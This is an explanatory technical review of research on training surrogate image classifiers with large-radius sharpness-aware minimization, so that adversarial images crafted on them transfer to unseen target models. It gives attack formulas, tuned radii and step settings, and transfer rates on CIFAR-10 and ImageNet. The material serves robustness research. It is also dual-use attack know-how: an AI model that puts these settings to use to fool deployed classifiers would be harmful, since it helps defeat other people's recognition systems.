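# Training surrogate models for transfer attacks with large-radius sharpness-aware minimization

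## Transfer attacks and how sharpness-aware minimization works

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. The standard methods for making one need access to the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because they follow the gradient of the classifier's error. An attacker without that access can train a separate classifier, the surrogate model, and craft images that fool it, hoping they will also fool the target model, the classifier under attack. This is a transfer attack, and it often works even between networks of quite different design.

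Most work on transfer attacks has tried to improve the procedure that alters the image. A smaller body of work studies how to train the surrogate, and one method it uses is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to improve accuracy on new data. It trains the model so that the loss is low throughout a small ball around its weights, not just at the weights themselves. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) both found that surrogates trained with SAM produce images that transfer better. *Going Further* also found that the ball should be several times larger than the one people choose for accuracy.

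### What the attacker knows and does

In the threat model that Gubri and colleagues use, the attacker knows neither the target's weights nor its architecture and sends it no queries. Attacks that learn from the target's answers to queries form a separate family. The attacker does have one large advantage, the ability to train a surrogate on the same training data as the target. Getting that data is easy in these experiments because anyone can download the datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection in a thousand classes). The assumption is much more generous to the attacker when the target is a company's private classifier.

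The no-query rule also limits how the attacker may tune the surrogate. An attacker who tried twenty training settings against the real target and kept the best one would still be querying it. Gubri and colleagues therefore chose SAM's settings on a separate group of validation targets, with separate images, before measuring success on the targets they report.

Their attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues also run targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. These succeed far less often.

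Both studies craft images with gradients of the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class little probability. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attack raises it by changing the pixels. In its simplest form, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call the fast method, the attack takes a single step:

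x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the loss, and ε the perturbation budget, which is the most any pixel value may change. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the attacker would raise it most by changing every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss, and the sign of the gradient gives that direction.

The loss is not linear, so one big step often overshoots. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

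xᵢ₊₁ = Clip_ε { xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, y)) }

The clipping operator keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range of intensities. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, gives the full formula. The attack is also called I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one intensity level out of 255 per step and stopped early; for a budget of four levels, their rule gives five steps. Gubri and colleagues, with the same budget of 4/255, run 50 steps of ε/10. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the ε limit after ten steps, and the other forty let pixels change direction as the gradient changes.

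Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) by default. It differs little from BIM, so the choice of attack is unlikely to explain the results where the two studies disagree. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a widely used attack library, treats BIM as the special case of PGD with a per-pixel limit and no random starting point. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes full PGD as restarting from many random points within the budget to explore more of the loss surface.

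### Counting successes

The transfer rate is the percentage of adversarial images, crafted on the surrogate, that the target misclassifies. Gubri and colleagues start from 1,000 test images that every target classifies correctly, so the rate is zero without any perturbation and a target's ordinary mistakes can't inflate it. The headline figures are averages over ten targets per dataset. On ImageNet these range from ResNet-50, the surrogate's own architecture, to two vision transformers, which have a quite different design. On CIFAR-10 the researchers ran every experiment three times, each time with a newly trained surrogate and a fresh sample of images.

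Zhang and colleagues define success a little more strictly than Gubri and colleagues. The surrogate and target must both classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. Gubri and colleagues would also count an altered image that fools only the target. Such cases should be rare when a strong attack is run on an accessible surrogate, but they are one reason not to compare the two studies' percentages directly.

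The budget matters far more. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 surrogate reached a transfer rate against DenseNet-121 of 70.7% at 4/255, 93.0% at 8/255 and 98.6% at 16/255. At the largest budget, almost any decent surrogate succeeds against that target, which leaves little room for improvement. Differences between surrogates are easiest to see at small budgets or against difficult targets.

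### Weights and pixels

Transfer attacks with SAM-trained surrogates involve two kinds of perturbation, which the notation does little to distinguish. During training, SAM perturbs only the surrogate's weights, by a distance of up to ρ. After training, the attack keeps those weights fixed and perturbs the image by up to ε.

The two distances are also measured differently, so ρ = 0.4 and ε = 4/255 can't be compared directly. The budget ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. At 4/255, every one of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image may move by about 1.6% of its range. The radius ρ is the Euclidean length of the change to all the weights together. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so a shift of length 0.4, spread evenly, would change each of them by less than 0.0001.

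Adversarial training is easy to confuse with SAM because their formulas look nearly the same. Both minimize a worst-case loss, but adversarial training finds the worst case by altering the images with the weights fixed, so it works directly on the space in which the attack will later take place. SAM alters the weights instead, and it is far from obvious that a surrogate whose loss is flat in its weights should produce better adversarial images. The proposed explanations involve input smoothness (how little the loss gradient changes as the image changes) and gradient similarity (how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the target's).

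### The SAM update

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low training loss L(w). SAM replaces this with a min-max problem:

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ]

The inner maximization finds the highest loss that any shift v of length at most ρ can produce. This loss equals L(w) plus the rise from L(w) to the worst point nearby. That rise is the sharpness of the loss at w, and flatness is its opposite. SAM therefore minimizes the loss and the sharpness together.

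Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network with millions of weights. SAM approximates it, and one training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(w) on the current batch of training images.
2. Climb to the shifted weights w + ρ g/‖g‖. Dividing by the gradient's length makes this ascent step exactly ρ long, however steep or gentle the slope.
3. Compute a second gradient, g′ = ∇L(w + ρ g/‖g‖), at the shifted weights.
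4. Go back to w and descend with the second gradient: w ← w − η g′, where η is the learning rate.

In practice, step 4 also includes weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. Gubri and colleagues compute it at the original weights rather than the shifted ones.

This procedure uses two approximations. In step 2, SAM treats the loss as linear within the ball, so it takes the highest point to be at distance ρ in the direction of the gradient. In step 4, SAM ignores the shift's dependence on w, because an exact derivative of the loss at the shifted point would involve second derivatives, which are slow to compute. Each update then takes two forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training takes one. Training the surrogate therefore requires about twice the computation, but crafting the images afterwards requires no more than before.

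SAM adds one setting, the radius ρ. Foret and colleagues made 0.05 the default after searching between 0.01 and 0.5. Gubri and colleagues note that two later studies of accuracy searched up to 0.2 and 0.3. For transfer, they prefer a radius of 0.3 to 0.4, which is six to eight times the default but within the range that Foret and colleagues searched.

### One step by numbers

A made-up loss with two weights, L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²), illustrates what the radius does. The loss is steep along w₁ and shallow along w₂. At the starting weights (0.1, 0.5), the ordinary gradient is (1, 0.5), with length 1.118.

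| Radius ρ | Shifted weights | Gradient for the update | Steep part ÷ shallow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | (0.10, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | (0.145, 0.522) | (1.45, 0.52) | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | (0.458, 0.679) | (4.58, 0.68) | 6.7 |

At the default radius, SAM changes the update only modestly. At a radius of 0.4, the push along the steep direction is more than four times what ordinary training would give, while the push along the shallow direction grows by about a third. For a quadratic loss like this one, SAM multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature λ by exactly 1 + ρλ/‖g‖. This increase is largest along steep directions and is proportional to the radius. It also grows as training proceeds and ‖g‖ shrinks, because the ascent step keeps its length ρ even when the gradient is close to zero.

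SAM takes a gradient at the shifted weights and applies it at the current ones. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) propose that this helps because the second gradient, applied at the current weights, points more nearly towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the first gradient does, so stepping the opposite way moves the weights away from that loss more directly. They object to the common explanation that SAM finds the worst point in the ball and lowers the loss there, since the update moves the current weights and not the shifted ones. The toy valley is consistent with their explanation. Within a ball of radius 0.4 around (0.1, 0.5), the highest loss lies in a direction about 6 degrees off the steep axis. The ordinary gradient points 27 degrees off that axis, and SAM's second gradient points 8 degrees off it.

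Their evidence is weaker for real networks. They plot the loss around a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and repeatedly find the same pattern. They also prove a version of it, but only where a quadratic that curves upward in every direction describes the loss well, and only for distances large enough that curvature outweighs slope. The same plots show that the approximation is often rough and varies considerably during training. Taking more ascent steps may not fix it and can make it worse.

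Both of SAM's shortcuts become less reliable as the ascent step gets longer, which is a particular concern for large-radius SAM. Chen and Zhou point out that a gradient from a point arbitrarily far away carries almost no information about the loss around the current weights. Experiments with ρ = 0.4 therefore provide evidence about the four-step recipe above, and only indirectly about the min-max problem that motivated it.

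### How the radius decides between minima

A second made-up example shows that the radius can change which solution is best under SAM's objective, not just the path to it. Suppose the loss has two basins, far apart, and let u be the distance from the weights to the bottom of the basin they are in. One basin is deep and sharp, with loss 10u². The other is shallower and wider, with loss 0.05 + 0.5u². The sharp basin is best under the ordinary training loss because its minimum is 0, compared with 0.05 for the wide basin.

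SAM's objective compares the worst loss within ρ of each minimum. At the default radius of ρ = 0.05, that loss is 0.025 for the sharp basin and 0.051 for the wide one, so the sharp basin is still better under this objective. At ρ = 0.4, the values are 1.6 and 0.13, so the wide basin is better. The ranking reverses where 10ρ² = 0.05 + 0.5ρ², at a radius of about 0.073. However, the wide basin has a higher training loss at its minimum, so a large radius can make the model fit the training data somewhat less well.

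SAM takes only local steps, but in this example those steps are enough to make it favor the wide basin. The ordinary gradient shrinks to zero as the weights approach the bottom of either basin. SAM's second gradient does not, because the ascent step first moves the weights a distance ρ up the wall. With ρ = 0.4, the second gradient just beside the bottom has size 8 in the sharp basin and 0.4 in the wide one. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights then move 0.08 in the sharp basin, where they keep bouncing between the walls, and 0.004 in the wide one, where they come almost to rest. Whether real networks present such a clear choice between basins is an empirical question. Gubri and colleagues think that something similar happens, and that large-radius SAM avoids deep, sharp holes into which ordinary training sinks.

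### Measuring sharpness

To check whether a trained network really is flatter, researchers look at the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, the matrix of all its second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The studies here use two summaries of them:

- The top eigenvalue is the curvature along the single sharpest direction. At a minimum, the worst rise in loss within a small radius ρ is about ½ρ² times this number.
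- The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Divided by the number of weights and multiplied by ½ρ², it gives the average rise for a shift of length ρ in a random direction.

In the two-weight valley above, the top eigenvalue is 10 and the trace is 11. The sharp basin has a curvature of 20 and the wide one has a curvature of 1. The top eigenvalue and the trace can differ widely in a large network, where a few very sharp directions may sit among millions of nearly flat ones.

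The Hessian of a network with 25 million weights would have some 600 trillion entries, too many to write out in practice. Software instead estimates the two summaries from products of the matrix with chosen vectors, which take about as much work as a few gradients. Gubri and colleagues do this after every epoch (a full pass through the training data), on a random thousand of the CIFAR-10 training images. Foret and colleagues had already used the top eigenvalue to show that SAM reduces sharpness. The eigenvalue was about 24 at the end of ordinary training and about 1.0 with SAM.

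Both measures describe the curvature at the weights, in a neighbourhood small enough for a quadratic to fit the loss. A radius of 0.4 may reach well beyond that neighbourhood. A network can have a low top eigenvalue even if its loss rises steeply a short distance from the weights.

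## Experiments that vary the radius

An ordinarily trained surrogate produces the adversarial images that fool other models most often about a third or two thirds of the way through training, even though its accuracy keeps rising until the end. Attackers knew this before anyone tried SAM, and they usually dealt with it by stopping the surrogate's training early. Gubri and colleagues tried to explain why early stopping works, and their explanation led them to SAM and its radius.

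### Transfer peaks when the learning rate drops

They trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and ran the attack after every epoch. The learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the ten targets, the transfer rate was highest between epochs 51 and 55. It jumped again after the second drop and then declined. On ImageNet, where training lasted 90 epochs and the learning rate fell at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch for most targets also came shortly after a drop (31, 35, 62 or 67). The exceptions were the two vision transformers, against which the transfer rate was low and levelled off.

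To test whether the peak came from the learning-rate drop or just from training for about 50 epochs, Gubri and colleagues trained five surrogates with a single drop each, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in transfer rate followed the drop every time, though it was smaller at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial, fast phase of learning. With a constant learning rate, the transfer rate reached a plateau and never peaked.

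Sharpness, measured by the top eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, also fell abruptly after each drop in the learning rate, then rose slowly while transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues picture the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between its walls. After the learning rate drops, they descend into the valley, where transfer is best. With further training, they sink into a narrow hole, where what the network has learned is too specific to that network.

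To check the first part of this account, they used a measure from Schneider and colleagues that estimates whether a training step overshoots the lowest point along its direction. Steps overshot more in the five epochs before each drop than in the epochs just after it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004 for the second drop and far smaller for the first), but the test treats successive steps of a training run as independent, which they aren't.

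Other researchers had explained early stopping differently, proposing that a network learns robust features, meaning patterns in the image that small adversarial changes can't disrupt, before it learns brittle ones. If so, a surrogate whose training images contain mostly brittle features should keep improving with longer training. Gubri and colleagues trained such a surrogate, and its transfer rate peaked and then declined, much like those of surrogates trained on robust features or on the original images. They then varied the target instead, attacking one model trained on robust features and three trained on brittle ones. The same epoch of the surrogate's training was best against all four.

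These results count against the robust-features account, but they don't show that sharpness is the explanation instead. Dropping the learning rate changes the step size, the training loss and the sharpness at once, and any of these could explain the effect on transfer. SAM offers a cleaner test because it changes sharpness while the learning-rate schedule stays the same.

### The design

Surrogates trained with SAM use the same number of epochs, learning-rate schedule, momentum and weight decay as their ordinarily trained counterparts. The only deliberate difference is the use of SAM, with a radius that varies. On CIFAR-10, the targets share these training settings too. The attack is the 50-step BIM described earlier.

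Gubri and colleagues describe repeated training runs for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, where a single run takes far more compute. The variation in the ImageNet figures between runs is therefore unknown, but the main differences are large enough that it is unlikely to matter much.

The ten CIFAR-10 targets are three ResNets, two DenseNets, two VGG networks, a WideResNet, an Inception network and a ConvMixer. One of the ResNets is a ResNet-50, like the surrogate, but was trained separately. The ImageNet targets are ready-made models from the deep-learning library PyTorch.

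Gubri and colleagues chose the radius using validation targets that differ from the test targets but mostly come from the same families. For example, they validated on VGG11 and VGG16 and tested on VGG13 and VGG19, and they validated on DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169 and tested on larger DenseNets. This tuning follows the no-query rule, but it does not show that the chosen radius would suit an unfamiliar kind of network, because the attacker has in effect guessed the target's family correctly.

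The surrogate and target also share training data in every experiment, so we cannot tell whether a large radius would help less if the attacker had to collect different images.

### The sweep

The full numbers are in the first version of the study, from April 2023. Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 at ten radii between 0.05 and 1.0. The rates below, at a budget of 4/255, are averages over the validation targets and over nine test targets. The revision added a tenth test target, ConvMixer.

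| Radius ρ | Transfer rate, validation targets (%) | Transfer rate, test targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 0.05 (default) | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| 0.1 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| 0.2 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| 0.3 | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| 0.4 | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| 0.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| 0.6 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| 0.7 | 76.6 | 80.9 |
| 0.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| 1.0 | 58.6 | 64.4 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM at its default radius provides nearly four fifths of the improvement. Switching from ordinary training to the default radius raises the transfer success rate on the test targets by 23 points, and increasing the radius to 0.4 adds another 6. Those 6 points are still worth having, since they cut the share of images that fail to transfer from about 20% to 14%.

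The best radii range from 0.3 to 0.5, where the validation rates differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. For both groups of targets, the rate dips at 0.2, below its value at 0.1. The theory of SAM does not predict this dip. The probable explanation is a somewhat unlucky set of training runs, which would lower both rates at once because both groups are attacked with the same surrogates. Differences of about two points between neighbouring radii therefore deserve little weight.

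The benefit shrinks sharply at radii above 0.7. Surrogates trained at 0.8 or 1.0 still do better than ordinary ones, but by only about 8 points on the test targets. This may be because a gradient from a point too far from the current weights carries little information about the loss around them, as the previous section explained. A simpler explanation is that these surrogates are poor classifiers. Gubri and colleagues don't give their accuracy, so the sweep can't distinguish the two. With GSAM, a variant that changes how SAM uses its two gradients, a radius of 1.0 gave lower transfer rates than ordinary training against every target.

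In the revised study, Gubri and colleagues repeated the sweep with several variants of SAM, and the best radius was always larger than the default. Where they list the values, the chosen radius is four to eight times the default, such as 0.2 instead of 0.05 for GSAM and 3 instead of 0.5 for ASAM, an adaptive variant that measures the radius relative to the size of the weights. The improvement was tiny for LookSAM, which saves computation by recomputing the ascent step only once every five updates. The agreement among variants makes it less likely that the preference for a large radius is a quirk of one implementation. It is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies, because every experiment used the same dataset, surrogate architecture and validation targets.

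The revised study is inconsistent about the radius it used for plain SAM. The main text gives 0.3 as the best value and uses it to define large-radius SAM (l-SAM), but the appendix gives 0.4 in both the training description and the list of settings. The main results probably used 0.4, because the first version uses that value throughout and the revision reprints its results for individual targets unchanged. On ImageNet, those results average 48.7%, close to the headline figure of 48.8%. Results in the sweep vary so little between 0.3 and 0.5 that the choice hardly affects the conclusion.

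No comparable sweep exists for ImageNet. Gubri writes in his doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), that 0.4 is best for transfer on both datasets, but he also explains that he carried the value over from CIFAR-10 without further tuning. The ImageNet experiments show that 0.4 works well there, but not that it beats 0.2 or 0.6, and a sweep could well find a better value.

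### Large-radius SAM against ordinary training and early stopping

With ResNet-50 surrogates and a perturbation budget of 4/255, large-radius SAM reached an average transfer rate of 48.8% on ImageNet, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training and 20.0% for early stopping. The corresponding rates on CIFAR-10 were 85.5% for large-radius SAM, 56.1% for ordinary training and 70.2% for early stopping. Gubri and colleagues chose the early-stopping epoch fairly, by measuring transfer to the validation targets after every epoch and keeping the best one, which was epoch 54 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 66 on ImageNet.

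They also give results for each target at a smaller and a larger budget. The other rows below are averages of these results. For CIFAR-10, the rows at 2/255 and 8/255 cover nine of the ten targets.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training (%) | Early stopping (%) | Large-radius SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 56.1 | 70.2 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.4 | 96.1 | 99.0 |
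| ImageNet, 2/255 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

The ranking is the same in every row, and large-radius SAM also beats early stopping against every individual target at all three budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead is only 3 points because early stopping succeeds almost every time. Early stopping succeeds less often on ImageNet, where the lead grows with the budget from 17 points to 31. The largest gap for a single target is 47 points, against VGG19 on ImageNet at 8/255, where early stopping reached 35.9% and large-radius SAM reached 83.2%.

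Transfer rates vary widely around the averages, depending on the target model. On ImageNet at 4/255, 85.7% of images fooled the ResNet-50 target when the surrogate was trained with large-radius SAM, up from 44.5% with ordinary training. The rate rose from 8.0% to 20.5% against Inception v3, and from 1.8% to 4.0% and from 3.3% to 8.2% against the two vision transformers. Although the rate more than doubled against the transformers, more than nine images in ten still failed to fool them, so an attacker who expects a transformer would gain little from this change alone.

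An ordinary surrogate needs early stopping because its attacks transfer less well late in training. In the first version of the study, Gubri and colleagues found that the transfer rates of SAM surrogates rise or level off as training goes on, at both the default and the large radius. The attacker can therefore train to the end, without having to attack a set of validation targets after every epoch to choose a stopping point.

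SAM requires about twice the computation of ordinary training, while stopping early on CIFAR-10 requires only about a third as much as ordinary training. But running ordinary training for more epochs would probably not close the gap with SAM, because the late epochs hurt transfer.

The two radii are harder to compare directly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues report 77.3% for SAM at the default radius, 56.6% for ordinary training and 67.7% for early stopping. (The last two figures differ slightly from those in the table, by up to 2.5 points for early stopping, and the paper gives no reason.) The corresponding ImageNet figures are 18.7% for SAM, 13.3% for ordinary training and 14.5% for early stopping, but these come from a ResNet-18 surrogate, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 used for the 48.8% result.

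The 30-point gap between 18.7% and 48.8% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the radius. Gubri explains in a footnote to the thesis that he never trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with default-radius SAM because he lacked the computing power. A fair comparison has to use the ResNet-18 surrogates, for which both versions of the study plot transfer rates. The curve for the large radius lies above the curve for the default. The larger radius clearly improves transfer on ImageNet, but no published average gives the size of the improvement.

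### Whether better accuracy explains the gain

SAM was designed to make classifiers more accurate, and a more accurate surrogate might give better adversarial images because it has learned the classes better. If so, flatness would not explain the improvement, and an attacker could get the same benefit from any method that improves accuracy. Gubri and colleagues therefore compare the accuracy of their surrogates on the full test sets. AGSAM in the table combines ASAM and GSAM.

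| Dataset, surrogate and method | Ordinary training (%) | Default radius (%) | Large radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, SAM | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, ASAM | 69.8 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, AGSAM | 69.8 | 70.1 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, SAM | 75.7 | not trained | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, SAM | 94.5 | 95.3 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ASAM | 94.5 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
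| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, AGSAM | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.9 |

For plain SAM, it is fairly clear that the large radius doesn't improve transfer by making the surrogate more accurate. On ImageNet, it makes the surrogate less accurate than ordinary training, by 1.9 points for ResNet-18 and 1.2 for ResNet-50, but adversarial images made with it transfer much better. On CIFAR-10, the large-radius and ordinary surrogates are equally accurate to within the error, but their transfer rates differ by nearly 30 points.

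Gubri and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the benefit of a large radius is specific to transfer, but the results for the adaptive variants complicate it. On CIFAR-10, the large radius made ASAM 0.5 points more accurate and AGSAM 0.6 points more accurate. These gains are about the size of the reported error margins, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, a large radius can improve ordinary accuracy as well as transfer, at least for some variants on some datasets. Higher accuracy would still not explain why plain SAM transfers better with a large radius. But the results do mean that a loss of accuracy should not be treated as a necessary side effect of a good surrogate, or as a sign that the radius is large enough.

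Gubri's thesis is less favourable to large-radius SAM, reporting that it gives lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ordinary training. But he measured accuracy on the thousand images he used for the attack, which he had selected because every target classifies them correctly. Almost any decent network scores above 99% on such images, and the differences he found are fractions of a percentage point, so the figures on the full test set are a better guide to accuracy.

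A separate study, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), found nearly the same accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a different network, a PreActResNet-18. Accuracy was 95.6%, 95.5% and 94.7% at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, so the advantage had almost disappeared at 0.4. The researchers did not test transfer, but they attacked each network directly with 10-step PGD and found that networks became steadily harder to fool as the radius grew. At the smaller of two limits on the change to each pixel value, accuracy on attacked images was 39.6% after ordinary training and 56.1% at a radius of 0.4.

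The steady rise in robustness shows that the radius affects how a network responds to changes in the image even after its accuracy on clean images stops improving. It also makes the transfer results a little more surprising, because images that fool a large-radius surrogate are better at fooling other networks even though the surrogate itself appears to be harder to fool than an ordinary one.

### Whether any strong regularization would do

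A large radius is a form of strong regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Gubri and colleagues tested whether weight decay, another form of regularization, works as well. They trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005, for each of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

Stronger weight decay did not help. The best value for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 was 0.0005, the same value used to train the targets, and a smaller value worked better for ResNet-18. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a small network needs more freedom to imitate the larger ones it is meant to fool. They trained only one surrogate per combination, so the exact best values are uncertain. Even so, the results clearly differ from those for SAM, since the best weight decay was at or below its usual setting and the best SAM radius was several times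 the usual one.

The result for the two larger networks suggests another explanation, that a surrogate works better when its training resembles the target's. SAM is evidence against this as a general rule, because the CIFAR-10 targets all come from ordinary training, yet a SAM surrogate transfers to them better than an ordinary one does. The weight decay control rules out the idea that more regularization of any kind improves transfer, but it tests only one alternative to SAM and leaves open whether another regularizer could improve transfer as SAM does.

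### Sharpness at the large radius

The argument for a large radius is that it produces a flatter surrogate, and that a flatter surrogate transfers better. Gubri and colleagues leave a gap in this argument because they report no top Hessian eigenvalue or trace for any SAM surrogate, at the default radius or a larger one, or for any surrogate on ImageNet. They report these measures only for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where both fall with each drop in the learning rate. The first version of the paper and the thesis chapter have the same gap.

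SAM surrogates are very likely flatter than ordinary ones, since Foret and colleagues measured a large reduction in sharpness when they introduced SAM. But nobody has shown that a surrogate trained with a radius of 0.4 is flatter than one trained with 0.05, or that the difference is large enough to explain the better transfer.

It would be especially useful to measure sharpness at radii of 0.8 and 1.0, where transfer collapses. If sharpness kept falling there, flatness alone could not explain transfer. If it rose again, the flatness explanation would look much stronger. Measuring sharpness takes little compute compared with training, and Gubri and colleagues have published their code and trained models.

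Instead of making such measurements, they rely partly on earlier work by Kaddour and colleagues, who found that SAM with different radii ends up in different basins of the loss. This supports the idea that the radius changes which solution training finds, as in the two-basin example of the previous section, but it doesn't show which basin is flatter or why a flat one should help an attacker.

### Repeats by other researchers

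No later study appears to have repeated the radius sweep, either on the original models or on larger or newer ones. The preference for 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore based on one group's experiments with one surrogate architecture and one small dataset, plus a single value that also worked on ImageNet without tuning.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a second sweep. They trained SAM surrogates at five strengths on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, capping the strength to keep accuracy above 90%. But they used the five strengths to study input smoothness, which generally improved as the strength increased. Their main tables of transfer rates include only one SAM surrogate per dataset, so they do not show how transfer depends on the radius. The tables do confirm that SAM helps. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, for instance, the transfer rate from a ResNet-18 surrogate to a ResNet-50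 target rose from 54.3% to 76.1%.

The first version of the study lists batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 128 for ImageNet, and the revision lists the reverse. Anyone repeating the sweep would first have to determine which is correct, because the best radius may depend on the batch size. SAM computes its ascent step from a single batch, and smaller batches give noisier gradients.

Much of the later work on flatness and transfer looks for flatness around the adversarial image instead of in the surrogate's weights. Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, describe a growing interest in applying SAM and its variants to the image, so that it sits in a region of pixel space where small changes have little effect on the attack. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extends this approach to several surrogates at once,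 with a separate worst-case perturbation of the image for each. These methods use surrogates that are already trained and have no radius in weight space to tune.

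## Comparison with other ways of training a flat surrogate

Other training methods besides SAM also lead to flat weights. If flatness is what makes a surrogate useful to an attacker, they should raise the transfer rate too. Gubri and colleagues compared SAM with weight averaging, five modified versions of SAM and a light form of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested a direct penalty on the weight gradient. Some of these methods need much less computation than SAM.

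### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is the simplest of these methods. Training runs as usual, but from some epoch onwards the attacker also keeps a running average of the weights:

w_SWA ← (l · w_SWA + w) / (l + 1)

Here w is the current weights and l is the number of earlier sets of weights already in the average. The averaging does not affect training, and the attacker uses the final w_SWA as the surrogate. SWA is based on the idea that SGD tends to move around the edge of a region of good weights without reaching its middle, and that the average lies closer to the middle.

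Gubri and colleagues averaged the weights from the end of each epoch in the last quarter of training. They then recomputed the normalization layers' statistics with one forward pass over the training data on CIFAR-10 and over a tenth of it on ImageNet. The whole procedure takes practically the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

SWA improves transfer only slightly over ordinary training. With ResNet-50 surrogates and a budget of 4/255, it raised the transfer rate from 17.8% to 20.8% on ImageNet and from 56.1% to 60.3% on CIFAR-10. Early stopping did almost as well as SWA on ImageNet and 10 points better on CIFAR-10, with less computation.

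Gubri and colleagues explain this weakness by arguing that SWA finds a flatter point in the basin that SGD has already reached, while SAM reaches other basins, some of which make better surrogates. The evidence comes from *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, in which Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) trained networks from the same starting weights and measured the loss along the straight line between two finished networks. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks share a basin. Kaddour and colleagues found no barrier between the ordinary network and the SWA network, but a high one between the ordinary network and the SAM network, both for classifying CIFAR-100 images and for summarizing Python code.

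Neither task involved adversarial images, and Gubri and colleagues do not report the same check on their own surrogates. On a third task, predicting the functions of proteins, SAM and ordinary training instead seemed to end in the same basin of the test loss. The basin account is therefore a reasonable guess about transfer, but nobody has tested it directly.

Kaddour and colleagues' sharpness measurements cast doubt on the simpler explanation that SAM does better because it is flatter. On CIFAR-100, the top eigenvalue was 673 after ordinary training, 265 with SWA and 237 with SAM, so SWA was nearly as flat as SAM. If the same holds for the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the top eigenvalue can't explain why default-radius SAM beat SWA by 17 points there. On the code task, however, SWA was no flatter than ordinary training (16.8 against 16.7), while SAM was clearly flatter (11.3).

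SWA may also have done badly because it averaged weights from the last quarter of training. By then the learning rate was a hundredth of its initial value, so the weights hardly moved and the average combined nearly identical networks. Those networks also came from late in training, when transfer has already declined.

An earlier experiment suggests that this matters. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues trained a finished ImageNet ResNet-50 for a few more epochs at a constant, high learning rate, collecting the weights four times per epoch. They mainly used the collected networks as an ensemble, but also tested the average of the weights as a single surrogate. Averaging reduced the top eigenvalue from 558 to 30 and raised the transfer rate against another ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 84.9%.

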